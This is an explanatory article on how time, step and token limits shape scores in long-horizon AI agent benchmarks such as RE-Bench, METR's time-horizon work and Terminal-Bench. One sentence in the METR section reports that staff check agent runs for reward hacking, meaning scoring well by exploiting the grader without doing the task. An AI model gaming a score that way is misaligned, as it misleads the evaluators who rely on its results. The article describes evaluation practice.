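# Time limits and step limits in long-horizon agent benchmarks

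## What time limits and step limits do in an agent evaluation

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring how well AI agents work. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and reads the result. This loop may never end, because the agent can keep trying to repair a program it will never fix, or start a command that never finishes. Most benchmarks therefore cap each run at a set number of minutes, steps, tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes text) or dollars. The software around the model, called the harness, gives the model its task, carries out its actions and enforces the cap.

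On short tasks, a time or step limit is mostly a safeguard. It matters more on long-horizon tasks, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines as those whose outcome depends on keeping track of earlier work, or recovering from errors, across many interactions. On these tasks, the limit can determine which agent ranks first and how long an agent keeps working. It also makes failures harder to interpret, because an agent that reaches the limit might have been able to do the task with a higher one.

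### An eight-hour run

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 26 engineering tasks, one of which is to design an electric aircraft. The agent receives a written brief, a working starting design, a parts catalog and the autopilot's code. It has up to eight hours to measure parts with a limited number of bench tests, write its own physics models, change the design and use its twelve test flights. It cannot run the simulator that grades it. After the run, that simulator flies the submitted aircraft 34 times, over three missions and in varying wind and build conditions that the agent never sees. The task has no pass mark, so the agent can always find more to improve.

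The time limit appears once, in the instructions. Between the model's turns, the harness checks whether time has run out. If it has, the harness stops the run and the grader scores the work as it stands. The agent can also finish early by making a final submission.

### Four choices

The limit on the aircraft task could have differed in its unit, its size, the information the agent has about it, or how the grader treats a run that reaches it.

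*Setting Limits*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), defines the six kinds of limit that Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, supports. A time limit counts elapsed real time, including the time a model takes to answer and a command takes to finish. The aircraft task's wall-clock limit is a time limit. A working limit excludes time spent waiting, for example while a request is in a queue or the software retries one that the model's provider rejected. A turn limit counts calls to the model. A message limit counts every message in the conversation, including each command's result, so one turn often adds several. A token limit measures the amount of text, and a cost limit converts that amount into money at the model's prices.

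Each kind of limit leaves some resource unrestricted. Under a wall-clock limit, a fast model can take many more steps than a slow one, and a congested server reduces the time an agent has to work. Under a step limit, speed does not matter, and an agent can reason for pages before each action or put ten commands into one script. A token budget limits reasoning but not the time an agent spends waiting for a computation to finish. An agent normally rereads the whole conversation at every step, so later steps use more tokens than earlier ones. UK AISI therefore lets designers count only the tokens the model writes, or a weighted total, such as a tenth of the tokens it reads plus all the tokens it writes.

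"Step" has no standard meaning. In *scBench* (2026), a benchmark of gene-activity analysis in single cells, a step is one full cycle in which the model writes a response and the harness extracts the first block of code, runs it and returns the output. Elsewhere a step may be a single click or tool call. Even with a fixed definition, a high step count may reflect a hard task or an inefficient agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run of 98 actions and 22 minutes in which only two actions changed anything outside the agent's own workspace, and notes that repeated failures can turn a 20-operation task into one of 80.

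OWE-Bench allows 4 to 18 hours depending on the task, and *AutoLab* (2026), a benchmark of research and engineering work, allows 2 to 12. The AutoLab team wanted to allow enough time for a realistic workflow while keeping the whole benchmark affordable. It scaled down some tasks by choosing small models, so that an agent could train several in the time allowed. Limits like these reflect a budget at least as much as a judgment about how long the task should take.

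The agent may not be told the limit at all. It may be told the total once at the start, as in the aircraft task, see a running count of what remains, or be able to check a clock. In *Morpheus.AI* (2026), a study of agents that build simulations of living tissue, the agent had four hours and could ask for the remaining time at any point. The software also blocked new simulations in the last ten minutes so that the agent had time to inspect its results and finalize its work. The stated limit, which the agent is told, can differ from the limit that the harness enforces, and an experimenter can vary one while holding the other fixed.

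Benchmarks differ in how they grade runs that time out. When an scBench run times out, the harness grades whatever is in the answer file, and gives zero if no file exists. In *TML-Bench* (2026), where agents build prediction models from tables of data, a run that exceeds its time limit counts as a timeout even if a submission file exists. Saving a rough answer early can therefore help an agent that times out on scBench, but on TML-Bench the agent must also stop in time. UK AISI warns that runs that hit a limit still receive a score, "nearly always" as incorrect.

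A grader must also decide whether the agent or the infrastructure caused a run to fail. The Morpheus.AI team reran infrastructure failures, such as an outage at the model's provider, from scratch with the full four hours, but counted timeouts as results. This division is sensible, although it penalizes the agent when a slow server causes a timeout.

### What a cut-off run shows

A run is cut off when the limit ends it before the agent does. Statisticians call the resulting observation censored, meaning that they know a quantity exceeds some value but not by how much. Suppose an agent would need time *T* to succeed at a task and the limit is *C*. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) describes the observed time as min(*T*, *C*), the smaller of the two. If the limit is 60 minutes and the agent succeeds after 40, the experimenter learns that *T* is 40 minutes. If the agent is still working at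 60 minutes, the experimenter learns only that *T* is more than 60 minutes. The agent might have succeeded a minute later, or it might never have succeeded, in which case *T* is infinite.

The unfinished work sometimes hints at whether the agent could have done the task with more time. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) contains a rubric for sorting failed runs by cause. A reviewer marks a timeout if, among other signs, the run lasted to within about 5% of its limit or the agent's last message announces an action that never happened. The reviewer can also add a second label for a bug or wrong answer in the work produced so far. An agent can both run out of time and be unable to do the task, so a run that timed out an hour into a mistaken approach should get both labels.

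An early stop, where the agent ends the run itself with much of its limit unused, is a different kind of failure. Raising the limit might have no effect on such an agent, or it might change when the agent stops.

### The budget curve

Because an agent's score depends on the limit, it is natural to study the budget curve, *S*(*B*), which is the agent's expected score when the limit is *B*. If the agent either passes or fails the task, and the limit does not change how the agent works, *S*(*B*) is the probability that *T* is at most *B*, so it never falls as *B* grows. When the task is scored by degree, as with the aircraft, the curve can also fall, because an agent with time left may make a good design worse. A leaderboard that uses a single limit reports one point on each agent's curve.

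An invented example shows how much results can depend on the time limit. Two agents attempt the same ten tasks. The fast agent solves five, after 4, 6, 9, 11 and 14 minutes, and would never solve the others. The slow agent is more capable and solves eight, after 12, 18, 22, 26, 31, 38, 45 and 54 minutes.

| Limit | Fast agent, tasks solved | Slow agent, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 | 1 |
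| 30 minutes | 5 | 4 |
| 45 minutes | 5 | 7 |
| 60 minutes | 5 | 8 |

The fast agent leads by five to one at 15 minutes, and the slow agent leads by eight to five at 60. Their curves cross at 31 minutes. Someone who saw only the 15-minute results would wrongly conclude that the slow agent is poor at these tasks, rather than that it needs more time.

Limiting steps instead of minutes changes the result again. If the fast agent takes four steps a minute and the slow agent takes one, a 40-step cap gives the fast agent ten minutes, in which it solves three tasks, and the slow agent forty minutes, in which it solves six. Average solving times are also misleading. The slow agent's successes take 19.5 minutes on average with a 30-minute limit and almost 31 minutes with a 60-minute limit. It looks faster under the tighter limit because the average leaves out its slower successes.

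Computer scientists faced this problem long before language-model agents existed. In *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms*, Hoos and Stützle (2013) studied randomized search programs whose answers are always correct but whose running time varies from run to run. They plotted the probability of success against running time, which is the budget curve of a pass-or-fail task, and noted that when two such curves cross, the comparison "depends entirely on the cutoff time". They also distinguished between having no deadline, having a fixed deadline, and having a solution that loses value the longer it takes. A benchmark with a hard time limit imitates the fixed deadline. If the limit is 60 minutes, a solution gets full credit at minute 59 and none at minute 61. This scoring suits a controller that must act by a certain moment better than it suits most engineering.

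Running every agent separately at every limit is the direct way to draw the curve, but Hoos and Stützle used a method that takes less computation. They ran a program many times up to one very high cutoff, recorded when each run succeeded, and calculated the share of runs that had succeeded by each earlier point. They often preferred to count the program's operations instead of seconds, because that count does not depend on the machine.

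*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) applies much the same method to agents working at the command line. Each run lasts up to three hours, and a task counts as solved at the first checkpoint where its score reaches 0.95. The same runs therefore give two curves, one of tasks solved against minutes and one of tasks solved against steps. Comparing the curves helps distinguish agents that need many steps from agents whose steps are slow.

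This is safe for a search program, because the cutoff does not affect how the program searches. But an agent that has read its limit in the instructions may work differently because of it.

### Speed tests, power tests and known deadlines

Psychologists have argued about the same shortcut for a century, a history Daniel Jurich tells in a chapter of Margolis and Feinberg's *Integrating Timing Considerations to Improve Testing Practices* (2020). In 1950 Harold Gulliksen formalized a distinction between two ideal types of test. A pure speed test measures how fast a person works, using items so easy that everyone would answer them correctly and a time limit so strict that nobody finishes. A pure power test measures how hard a problem a person can solve, using items of varying difficulty and no time limit. Most real exams are mixtures. They are meant to measure knowledge or skill but have time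 limits for practical reasons, so speed affects the score to some extent.

Power corresponds to the level at which a budget curve flattens out. *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* quotes L. L. Thurstone, who defined ability by the difficulty at which a person has an even chance of doing the task "in infinite time". In practice, a tester only needs to allow enough time that more would not help. In the invented example, the fast agent reaches that point at 14 minutes and the slow one at 54, so a 60-minute limit works as a power test of both. A 15-minute limit is a power test of the fast agent but largely a speed test of the slow one. A designer who wants to know what agents can do, and not how quickly, should check that the curves have flattened before the limit. On open-ended tasks, they may not flatten at any limit the designer can pay for.

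In the 1920s researchers tested whether time limits mattered by scoring one sitting at several limits. Ruch and Koerth gave 122 people an army intelligence test. They wrote in black pencil for the standard time, in blue for an equal period after that, and in red until they had finished. The scores after each stage ranked people in nearly the same order, which seemed to show that speed and ability were interchangeable. Davidson and Carroll objected in 1945 that the untimed score contained the timed one. Every answer in black pencil counted in both scores, so the two were bound to agree to some extent. Checkpoints from a single agent run have the same weakness, since a good first hour raises the score at every later checkpoint.

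A more damaging problem appeared in work by Polina Harik and colleagues on a medical licensing examination, where examiners randomly assigned some people more questions than others to answer in their time. Removing the final questions from the longer version did not reproduce the results of the shorter one. People with more questions ahead of them also did worse on the early questions. They had apparently paced themselves, adjusting their speed to the limit from the start.

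Pacing also makes the simplest check on a time limit, counting how many people fail to finish, less reliable. Examinees who hurry or guess near the end leave no blanks, so the limit looks generous. An agent that submits hasty work just before its deadline likewise isn't counted as cut off. A low share of cut-off runs is therefore weak evidence that the limit did not matter.

*Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) restates Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein's distinction between contract algorithms and interruptible algorithms. A contract algorithm receives its allowed running time as an input and can plan around it, but it may have no useful result if it is stopped sooner. An interruptible algorithm does not know when it will be stopped, so it must have its best answer so far ready at any moment.

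The standard way to make a contract algorithm interruptible is to run it repeatedly, doubling the time allowance each time (1, 2, 4, 8 minutes and so on), and keep the last completed result. If the stop comes just before the 8-minute run ends, almost 15 minutes have passed and the best finished result is from the 4-minute run. As the doubling continues, the worst-case ratio of elapsed time to the longest finished run approaches 4, and no other schedule guarantees a better ratio. Not knowing the deadline can therefore multiply the computing time needed by up to four, which gives some indication of how much it helps to be told the deadline.

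Language-model agents can behave in either way. An agent told it has eight hours may spend three of them building a simulator before it starts on the aircraft. That is reasonable with an eight-hour limit, but with a two-hour limit the agent would run out of time before starting on the aircraft. Another agent may keep a working design ready throughout and improve it until someone stops it.

Old logs can be re-scored at a lower time limit if the agent would have behaved the same under that limit, as it would if it never knew the limit or ignored it. In that case, scoring the work that exists two hours into an eight-hour run gives the same expected score as running the agent with a two-hour limit. If the agent paces itself, the re-scored figure will usually be too low, because an agent with two hours would have skipped the long preparation. It can also be too high, for instance if a short deadline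 makes the agent give up early or leave out its tests. The only way to find out is to run some agents under the shorter limit and compare, as Cole and colleagues did with half-length runs and midway snapshots of full-length ones. Logs can't be re-scored at a higher limit, because a two-hour log has no record of the third hour.

### One long run or several short ones

A fixed total of time or tokens can be used serially or in parallel. Serial use puts all of it into a single run, in which later work builds on earlier work. Parallel use divides it among several independent runs and submits one of the results. Two four-hour attempts at the aircraft use about as many agent-hours as one eight-hour attempt, but they finish in half the time if they run side by side.

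For a pass-or-fail task with a reliable way of recognizing success, the budget curve *S*(*t*), which gives the chance that a run of length *t* succeeds, determines whether one run of length *B* is better than several shorter ones. With *k* independent runs of length *B*/*k*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *S*(*B*/*k*))^*k*. If an agent has a 40% chance of solving a task in 30 minutes, the chance that at least one of two independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. A single 60-minute run is better only if its chance of success exceeds 64%.

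Restarting neither helps nor hurts some search programs, because their chance of success in the next minute does not depend on how long they have been running. Their curve is *S*(*B*) = 1 − 2^(−*B*/*m*), where *m* is the median time to a solution, and putting two runs of half the length into the formula above gives *S*(*B*) again. Restarting does help an agent that tends to commit to a wrong idea in its first minutes, because its chance of success falls as the run goes on. Hoos and Stützle show a program of this kind. Its success rate levels off at about 9%, and another program overtakes it after about 120 steps, but it does better than the other program overall if it is restarted about every 57 steps. Long runs are better when work accumulates, as when an agent must understand a large body of code before it can change any of it.

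The formula overstates the benefit of parallel attempts when nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. The agent designing an aircraft cannot use the simulator that will grade it, so it has to choose a design based on its own imperfect evidence. Cole and colleagues therefore compared one full-length run with two half-length runs, submitting whichever half-length result scored better on the cases the agent had been given. Choosing by the hidden grades would have shown the most that selection could achieve, but those grades are not available to anyone who has to deliver a design.

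## RE-Bench: experts and agents given the same hours

In November 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, released RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research engineering. METR gave human experts and AI agents the same tasks and compared their scores at equal totals of 2, 8 and 32 hours. Those agents are now far out of date, but the comparison is still a useful early example of a time budget deciding the ranking, because the leader changed with the total number of hours.

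METR is better known for its task-completion time horizon, which is also measured in hours. Those hours are the time a skilled person needs for a task, regardless of how long the agent takes, whereas RE-Bench's hours limit how long a person or an agent may work.

### The tasks and the score

The benchmark has seven tasks, ranging from speeding up GPU kernels (small programs that run on graphics chips) to fine-tuning language models, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview with METR's Neev Parikh. In the talk *METR Updates & Research Directions*, METR's Beth Barnes describes such tasks as optimization or prediction problems, where "you're trying to make a number go up". METR often adds a twist so that a memorized solution will not work. For example, one task is to build a model that fills in missing words without division or exponentiation, which standard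 designs rely on.

Someone working on such a task can measure their own progress and usually find something more to improve, so they can nearly always use extra time. The raw results come in different units, such as a program's running time or a model's error rate, so METR normalized them to a common scale to average across tasks and plot human scores against time. Experts worked in eight-hour attempts, and METR had collected about 44 expert-days of these attempts by the time of the talk.

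The budgets are wall-clock limits, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* puts at up to eight hours. Waiting time counts, which is one argument for giving experts and agents the same hours, since a 20-minute training run takes 20 minutes for both. Because of the eight-hour cap, a 32-hour total combines several attempts, which for people means four attempts of eight hours each.

### How eight hours became sixteen attempts

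METR divided an agent's total time into attempts of either 30 minutes or 2 hours, scored each result and kept the best. Eight hours allowed 16 half-hour attempts or 4 two-hour ones, and 32 hours allowed 64 half-hour attempts or 16 two-hour ones.

This procedure is called best-of-*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts. If one attempt has probability *F*(*x*) of scoring *x* or less, the best of *k* independent attempts has probability *F*(*x*)^*k* of doing so, because every attempt must score *x* or less. The average best score therefore rises with *k*, but it cannot exceed the highest score a single attempt can reach.

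For example, a hypothetical agent given half an hour scores 0 with probability 80%, 0.4 with probability 15% and 0.7 with probability 5%. Given two hours, it can attempt something more ambitious, which usually fails. It then scores 0 with probability 70%, 0.5 with probability 20% and 1.0 with probability 10%. The table gives the average score of its best attempt.

| Total time | Best of the 30-minute attempts | Best of the 2-hour attempts |
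|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 8 hours | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 32 hours | 0.69 | 0.91 |

With two hours in total, four 30-minute attempts beat one two-hour attempt. At eight hours, the two approaches score almost the same. At 32 hours, the 30-minute attempts have nearly reached their ceiling of 0.7, and sixteen two-hour attempts do much better. An evaluator who tested only one attempt length could underrate this agent at either the shortest or the longest total time.

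The same reasoning explains how the total time allowed can affect whether agents or people score higher. A short total mostly rewards a quick start, while a longer one gives more weight to the ability to accumulate results. An agent that writes a plausible solution within minutes has something to show for a very short budget, and repeated attempts give it more chances of a lucky result. But each new attempt starts over and discards whatever the agent learned in the last one. An expert may spend the first hour reading code and waiting for a first experiment, and have little to show after two hours, but can build on that work if six more hours remain.

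### Whether equal hours are a fair comparison

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that current agents are several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully. They write code faster and take fewer actions, since they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. Whether this makes equal hours unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company that needs a result by tonight benefits from the speed and has no reason to correct for it. Someone who wants to know whether an agent can do the research an expert can do should care more about the scores each side reaches when more time no longer helps.

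People also need time to learn an unfamiliar setting, and this can take up most of their time on a task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. An expert new to a RE-Bench task is in the contractors' position, so a two-hour score is probably a poor guide to what the same expert could do in two hours on a familiar project. The agent also starts without context, but it can read a large body of code in minutes.

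Best-of-*k* raises a different problem because it selects an attempt by its score. This is reasonable when the worker can measure the score during the task, as in the problems Barnes describes. A team could run sixteen agents, measure their kernels and use the fastest. It is less reasonable when the final grade is hidden, as in the OWE-Bench comparison of one full-length run with two half-length runs. Even a visible score can mislead if it is noisy, because the highest of sixteen measurements is probably partly due to luck. Measuring the chosen solution again would remove the advantage from luck.

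Human experts can also benefit from selection. Within one attempt, an expert who keeps copies of earlier versions can submit the best one. At 32 hours, if four different experts make the four human attempts, those attempts differ in skill as well as luck, whereas repeated runs of one agent differ only in luck. Taking the best score favors the side whose scores vary more, so it can favor the humans when the total time is large.

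Pacing could also bias the comparison. An expert with eight hours may still be preparing after two, so their score at that point may underestimate what they could do in a separate two-hour attempt.

### Hours a person needs

Kwa and colleagues reused RE-Bench when they introduced the time horizon. They combined its seven tasks with 97 software tasks from the HCAST collection, which take people between a minute and 30 hours, and 66 single-step tasks that take 1 to 30 seconds. They paid skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks while being timed.

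A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took in their successful attempts. The geometric mean is based on ratios, so for one hour and four hours it is two hours, which is twice the first and half the second. METR generally gives people the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to finish as quickly as possible.

RE-Bench needed different treatment because its tasks have no defined point of completion. Kwa and colleagues rated all seven at eight hours and set the pass mark for each at the average score of human runs that lasted seven to nine hours. An agent that reaches this mark in 40 minutes counts as having completed an eight-hour task. Eight hours was the time allowed in the original benchmark, but here it indicates the task's difficulty.

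Each agent attempts each task several times, and a logistic regression then estimates how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon and *β* determines how steeply the chance of success falls. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is one half. When *t* equals *h* the bracket is zero, so the horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

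In terms of odds, the formula is *p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)^*β*. Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, and found that horizons at 80% reliability were roughly a fifth as long. An 80% chance of success is odds of four to one, so 5^*β* = 4 and *β* is about 0.86. An agent with these values has an 80% chance of success on a 22-minute task, a 50% chance on a 110-minute task and about a 22% chance on an eight-hour task.

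The 50% threshold is a convention, and it is also where the data are most informative. A 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. Even near the 50% horizon, a model's success rate can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

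### The limits on METR's agent runs

METR now launches six independent agent runs on each task and caps the tokens and time for each run. Staff then check whether the model had enough tokens and whether the agent engaged in reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. METR doesn't report how long agents take, because the time varies greatly with the company serving the model and the setup around it.

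The limit is meant to work much as it does in a power test. If it is too low, runs that would have succeeded count as failures and the estimated horizon falls. The estimated horizon therefore always depends on the token budget, and the UK AI Security Institute has tested this dependence directly.

A higher cap would not directly help with every failure. Kwa and colleagues read a random sample of failed runs from two OpenAI models and sorted them by cause:

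| Cause of failure | GPT-4, November 2023 version | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeated failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Half of o1's failures came from giving up, which resembles stopping early. The older model more often used up its run repeating actions that had already failed. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks because it solved more of the easy ones, so the table does not show that newer models give up more readily on the same task. It does show that an agent can fail a long task without running out of time.

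### How solid the human hours are

The human times are also censored. People made 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and 286 succeeded. For most tasks, only the successful attempts count toward the task's length. Leaving out the experts who gave up makes a task look shorter than it is.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data and finds that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR expects lack of context to bias the horizons upward, because its contractors know less about a task than a professional who does similar work every day, so their times probably overestimate how long that professional would need.

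The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. If the tasks at some length are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon is too high, but the rate of growth hardly changes. The doubling time also changed by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's variations of the analysis.

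The same proportional increase in human time may not always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They fitted a flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI even though people take far longer over some of them. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

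### The November 2026 update

By early 2026 the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best agents. The tasks used to estimate the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR had enlarged the collection in January but acknowledged then that the new version had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do (METR, 2026). Locating the 50% point on a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes. If an agent succeeds at nearly every task, the data set a lower bound on its horizon but give little idea of how much higher it might be.

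Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Besides saturation, Cotra, who works at METR, attributed the noise to the collection having few very long tasks and to more of their human times being guesses. Analysis choices also began to matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in the regularization of its statistical model, which keeps fitted values from becoming extreme, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while earlier models' horizons changed less. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

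In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR on November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's updated task collection includes more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays this from MIT Technology Review. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

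Tasks of that length are expensive to time. Kwa and colleagues recorded more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The same hours would cover about 63 attempts at a 40-hour task, and some of those would fail. Estimating the human time takes much less work, but the scale then relies on guesses for tasks as long as those the best agents now work on.

Long tasks are also harder to grade. A program can check in seconds whether a kernel runs faster, but much of a researcher's week goes into choices that nobody can evaluate that quickly, such as which question to pursue. For the November update, METR had models design new evaluations, which its staff scored. It also had the models grade philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Progress on work that software can check may not carry over to this kind of work at the same rate. METR had already found that agents'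 performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score.

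## Terminal-Bench: timeouts on each task

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, sets a separate wall-clock limit for each task, whereas RE-Bench gave every task the same number of hours. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 contain 89 tasks, such as compiling old software, training small models and finding the password of an encrypted archive. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the failed runs on version 2.1 end in a timeout at the default limits. A change that affects only an agent's speed can therefore change its score.

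### How a run reaches its limit

Each task consists of an instruction, a container (an isolated Linux system with the task's files), a reference solution, a test program, and limits on processors, memory and time. The instruction is the only description of the problem that the agent receives. The time limit is in the task's settings, so the agent does not know it unless the instruction or the harness mentions it. An agent can use the system clock to work out how much time has passed, but not how much is left.

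In the task caffe-cifar-10, an agent can run out of time after a failed build. The agent has to build Caffe, an old deep-learning library, and train an image classifier with it. In version 2.0, the container exposed more processor cores than its memory could support, so compiling many files in parallel could use up the memory and crash the build. The agent then had to work out why the build had crashed and start again within the same time limit. If time runs out during the second build, the benchmark software stops the agent and starts the test program, which has its own time limit. The run fails because there is no trained classifier to test.

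An agent that times out can still pass, because the test program grades whatever the agent has left in the container. Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8% of graded timeouts pass. In those runs the agent had already produced a correct solution and was still working, perhaps checking it. TML-Bench would have counted these runs as timeouts.

Task contributors set the limits in Terminal-Bench 2.0 based on the resources they had used themselves, and some limits were too tight. Buchanan and colleagues audited the benchmark and found defects in 28 tasks, and their repairs became version 2.1. They raised limits where necessary to give the reference solution and the test program at least 1.5 times the resources they needed. Four tasks got more time. For the password task, they changed only the time and memory limits, and the average pass rate rose from 75% to 87%. The rate for caffe-cifar-10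 rose from 5% to 69%, but its instruction, container and tests also changed, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to the extra time.

This rule ensures that a task can be completed within its limit, but it may leave an agent little time to think. A reference solution is a script of commands already known to work. If its build takes 20 minutes and the limit is 30, an agent has ten minutes for reading, reasoning and every other command, and it cannot finish a second build if the first fails.

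### What agents do with more time

The share of failures that are timeouts ranges by harness from 18% for Google's Gemini CLI to 68% for Anthropic's Claude Code. Each harness ran a different set of models, so the models may account for some of the difference. The weakest agents mostly time out rather than finish with a wrong answer. They include GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.6 and two small open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 9B, all running in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own simple harness.

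We can't tell from these figures alone whether the weak agents were slow or unable to do the tasks. Buchanan and colleagues tested this by raising the limits up to 32-fold, which turns 15 minutes into eight hours. Few timeouts then remained, except among the small Qwen models. The small open models solved many more tasks as the limit rose, but their scores levelled off below those of the stronger agents. The original limits had therefore cut off some runs that would have succeeded with more time and others that would have failed anyway.

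The extra time also changed a comparison between harnesses. At the default limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2. With limits 32 times as long, the gap closed. For GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. This suggests that Codex mostly helps the model solve the same problems sooner. The default scores alone don't show whether it does that or helps the model solve harder problems.

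Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, ran 13 models on Terminal-Bench 2 with and without the benchmark's time and memory limits. They used their own harness and ran every task five times in each condition. They report that removing the limits typically raised scores by 5 to 10 points, though gains for individual models ranged from 0.7 to 11.9 points.

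| Model | Pass rate with limits | Pass rate without limits | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1% | 80.7% | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.7% | 74.2% | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6% | 43.4% | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

Without time limits, Opus 4.6 overtakes GPT-5.3 for first place and GPT-5.2 rises from ninth to fifth. The change at the top is within the margin of error of about four points per score, but GPT-5.2's gain is much too large to be noise. The two weakest models hardly gain. They seem to have been limited by ability rather than time, unlike the small open models in the other study.

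Most of the gain comes from a few tasks that repeatedly time out with the limits in place and that agents solve reliably without them. Gupta and colleagues name five:

- make-doom-for-mips, which involves building the game Doom for a different type of processor
- torch-pipeline-parallelism, which involves splitting a neural network's work into stages
- gpt2-codegolf, which involves writing a very short program that runs the language model GPT-2
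- caffe-cifar-10
- train-fasttext, which involves training a text classifier

Five tasks are 5.6% of the benchmark, so an agent that went from never solving them to always solving them would gain 5.6 points, which is also the average gain across the 13 models.

The experiment removed both kinds of limit at once, so it does not isolate the effect of time. In version 2.1, the only repair to gpt2-codegolf and torch-pipeline-parallelism was more memory, and their pass rates rose by just 3.3 and 1.7 percentage points. They would probably have risen more if memory had been the main obstacle, so time is the more likely one. Of the five tasks, only caffe-cifar-10 got a longer time limit in version 2.1. Pass rates on the other four are still between 2% and 18%, and some of those failures are probably still timeouts.

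### Slow servers and shared connections

In their logs, Gupta and colleagues noticed two causes of lost time that were outside the agents' control. One was the service that runs the model, which limits how many requests and tokens it can process per minute. When an evaluator exceeds that limit by running many tasks at once, calls to the model slow down or fail, and the harness has to retry them. The other was the network, because nearly every task requires the agent to download software and several runs on one machine share its connection.

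An invented example shows how these delays add up. An agent has 15 minutes for a task and needs 40 model calls. On a quiet machine, each call takes 8 seconds, the commands take 5 minutes in total and the downloads take 2, so the agent finishes in 12 minutes and 20 seconds. On a busy machine, the commands still take 5 minutes, but each call takes 12 seconds and the downloads take 8 minutes because four runs share the connection. The same work now takes 21 minutes, so the agent times out.

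An agent can save some of this time by sending several commands in one turn, which reduces the number of calls. Gupta and colleagues found that this helped Gemini and Grok models. Claude models spent more effort reasoning about what the terminal would look like after each command, so batching did not clearly help them.

Elapsed time is not a good measure of how much work a model has done, either. In one comparison on competition mathematics, *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a model running in a harness called OpenCode wrote 25% less text than when it answered directly, but took 50% longer.

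Evaluators can remove some infrastructure problems from the results, but not all. Before analyzing how runs ended, Buchanan and colleagues excluded those that failed because of a crashed container, a login error or an interruption at the model's provider, which made up about 27% of all runs. A slow provider produces no such error, so a run that times out because of it is recorded as the agent's timeout. Gupta and colleagues instead counted every failure against the agent, so an outage directly lowers the pass rate. They did this because excluding runs can inflate a score.

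Buchanan and colleagues note that Anthropic has also shown that infrastructure settings alone can change coding agents' scores. They add that Anthropic ran each task 5 to 15 times in staggered batches for its own Terminal-Bench results on Claude Opus 4.6. This should average out busy and quiet periods, but it would not help an evaluator whose provider is always slow.

### A five-hour cap that few runs reach

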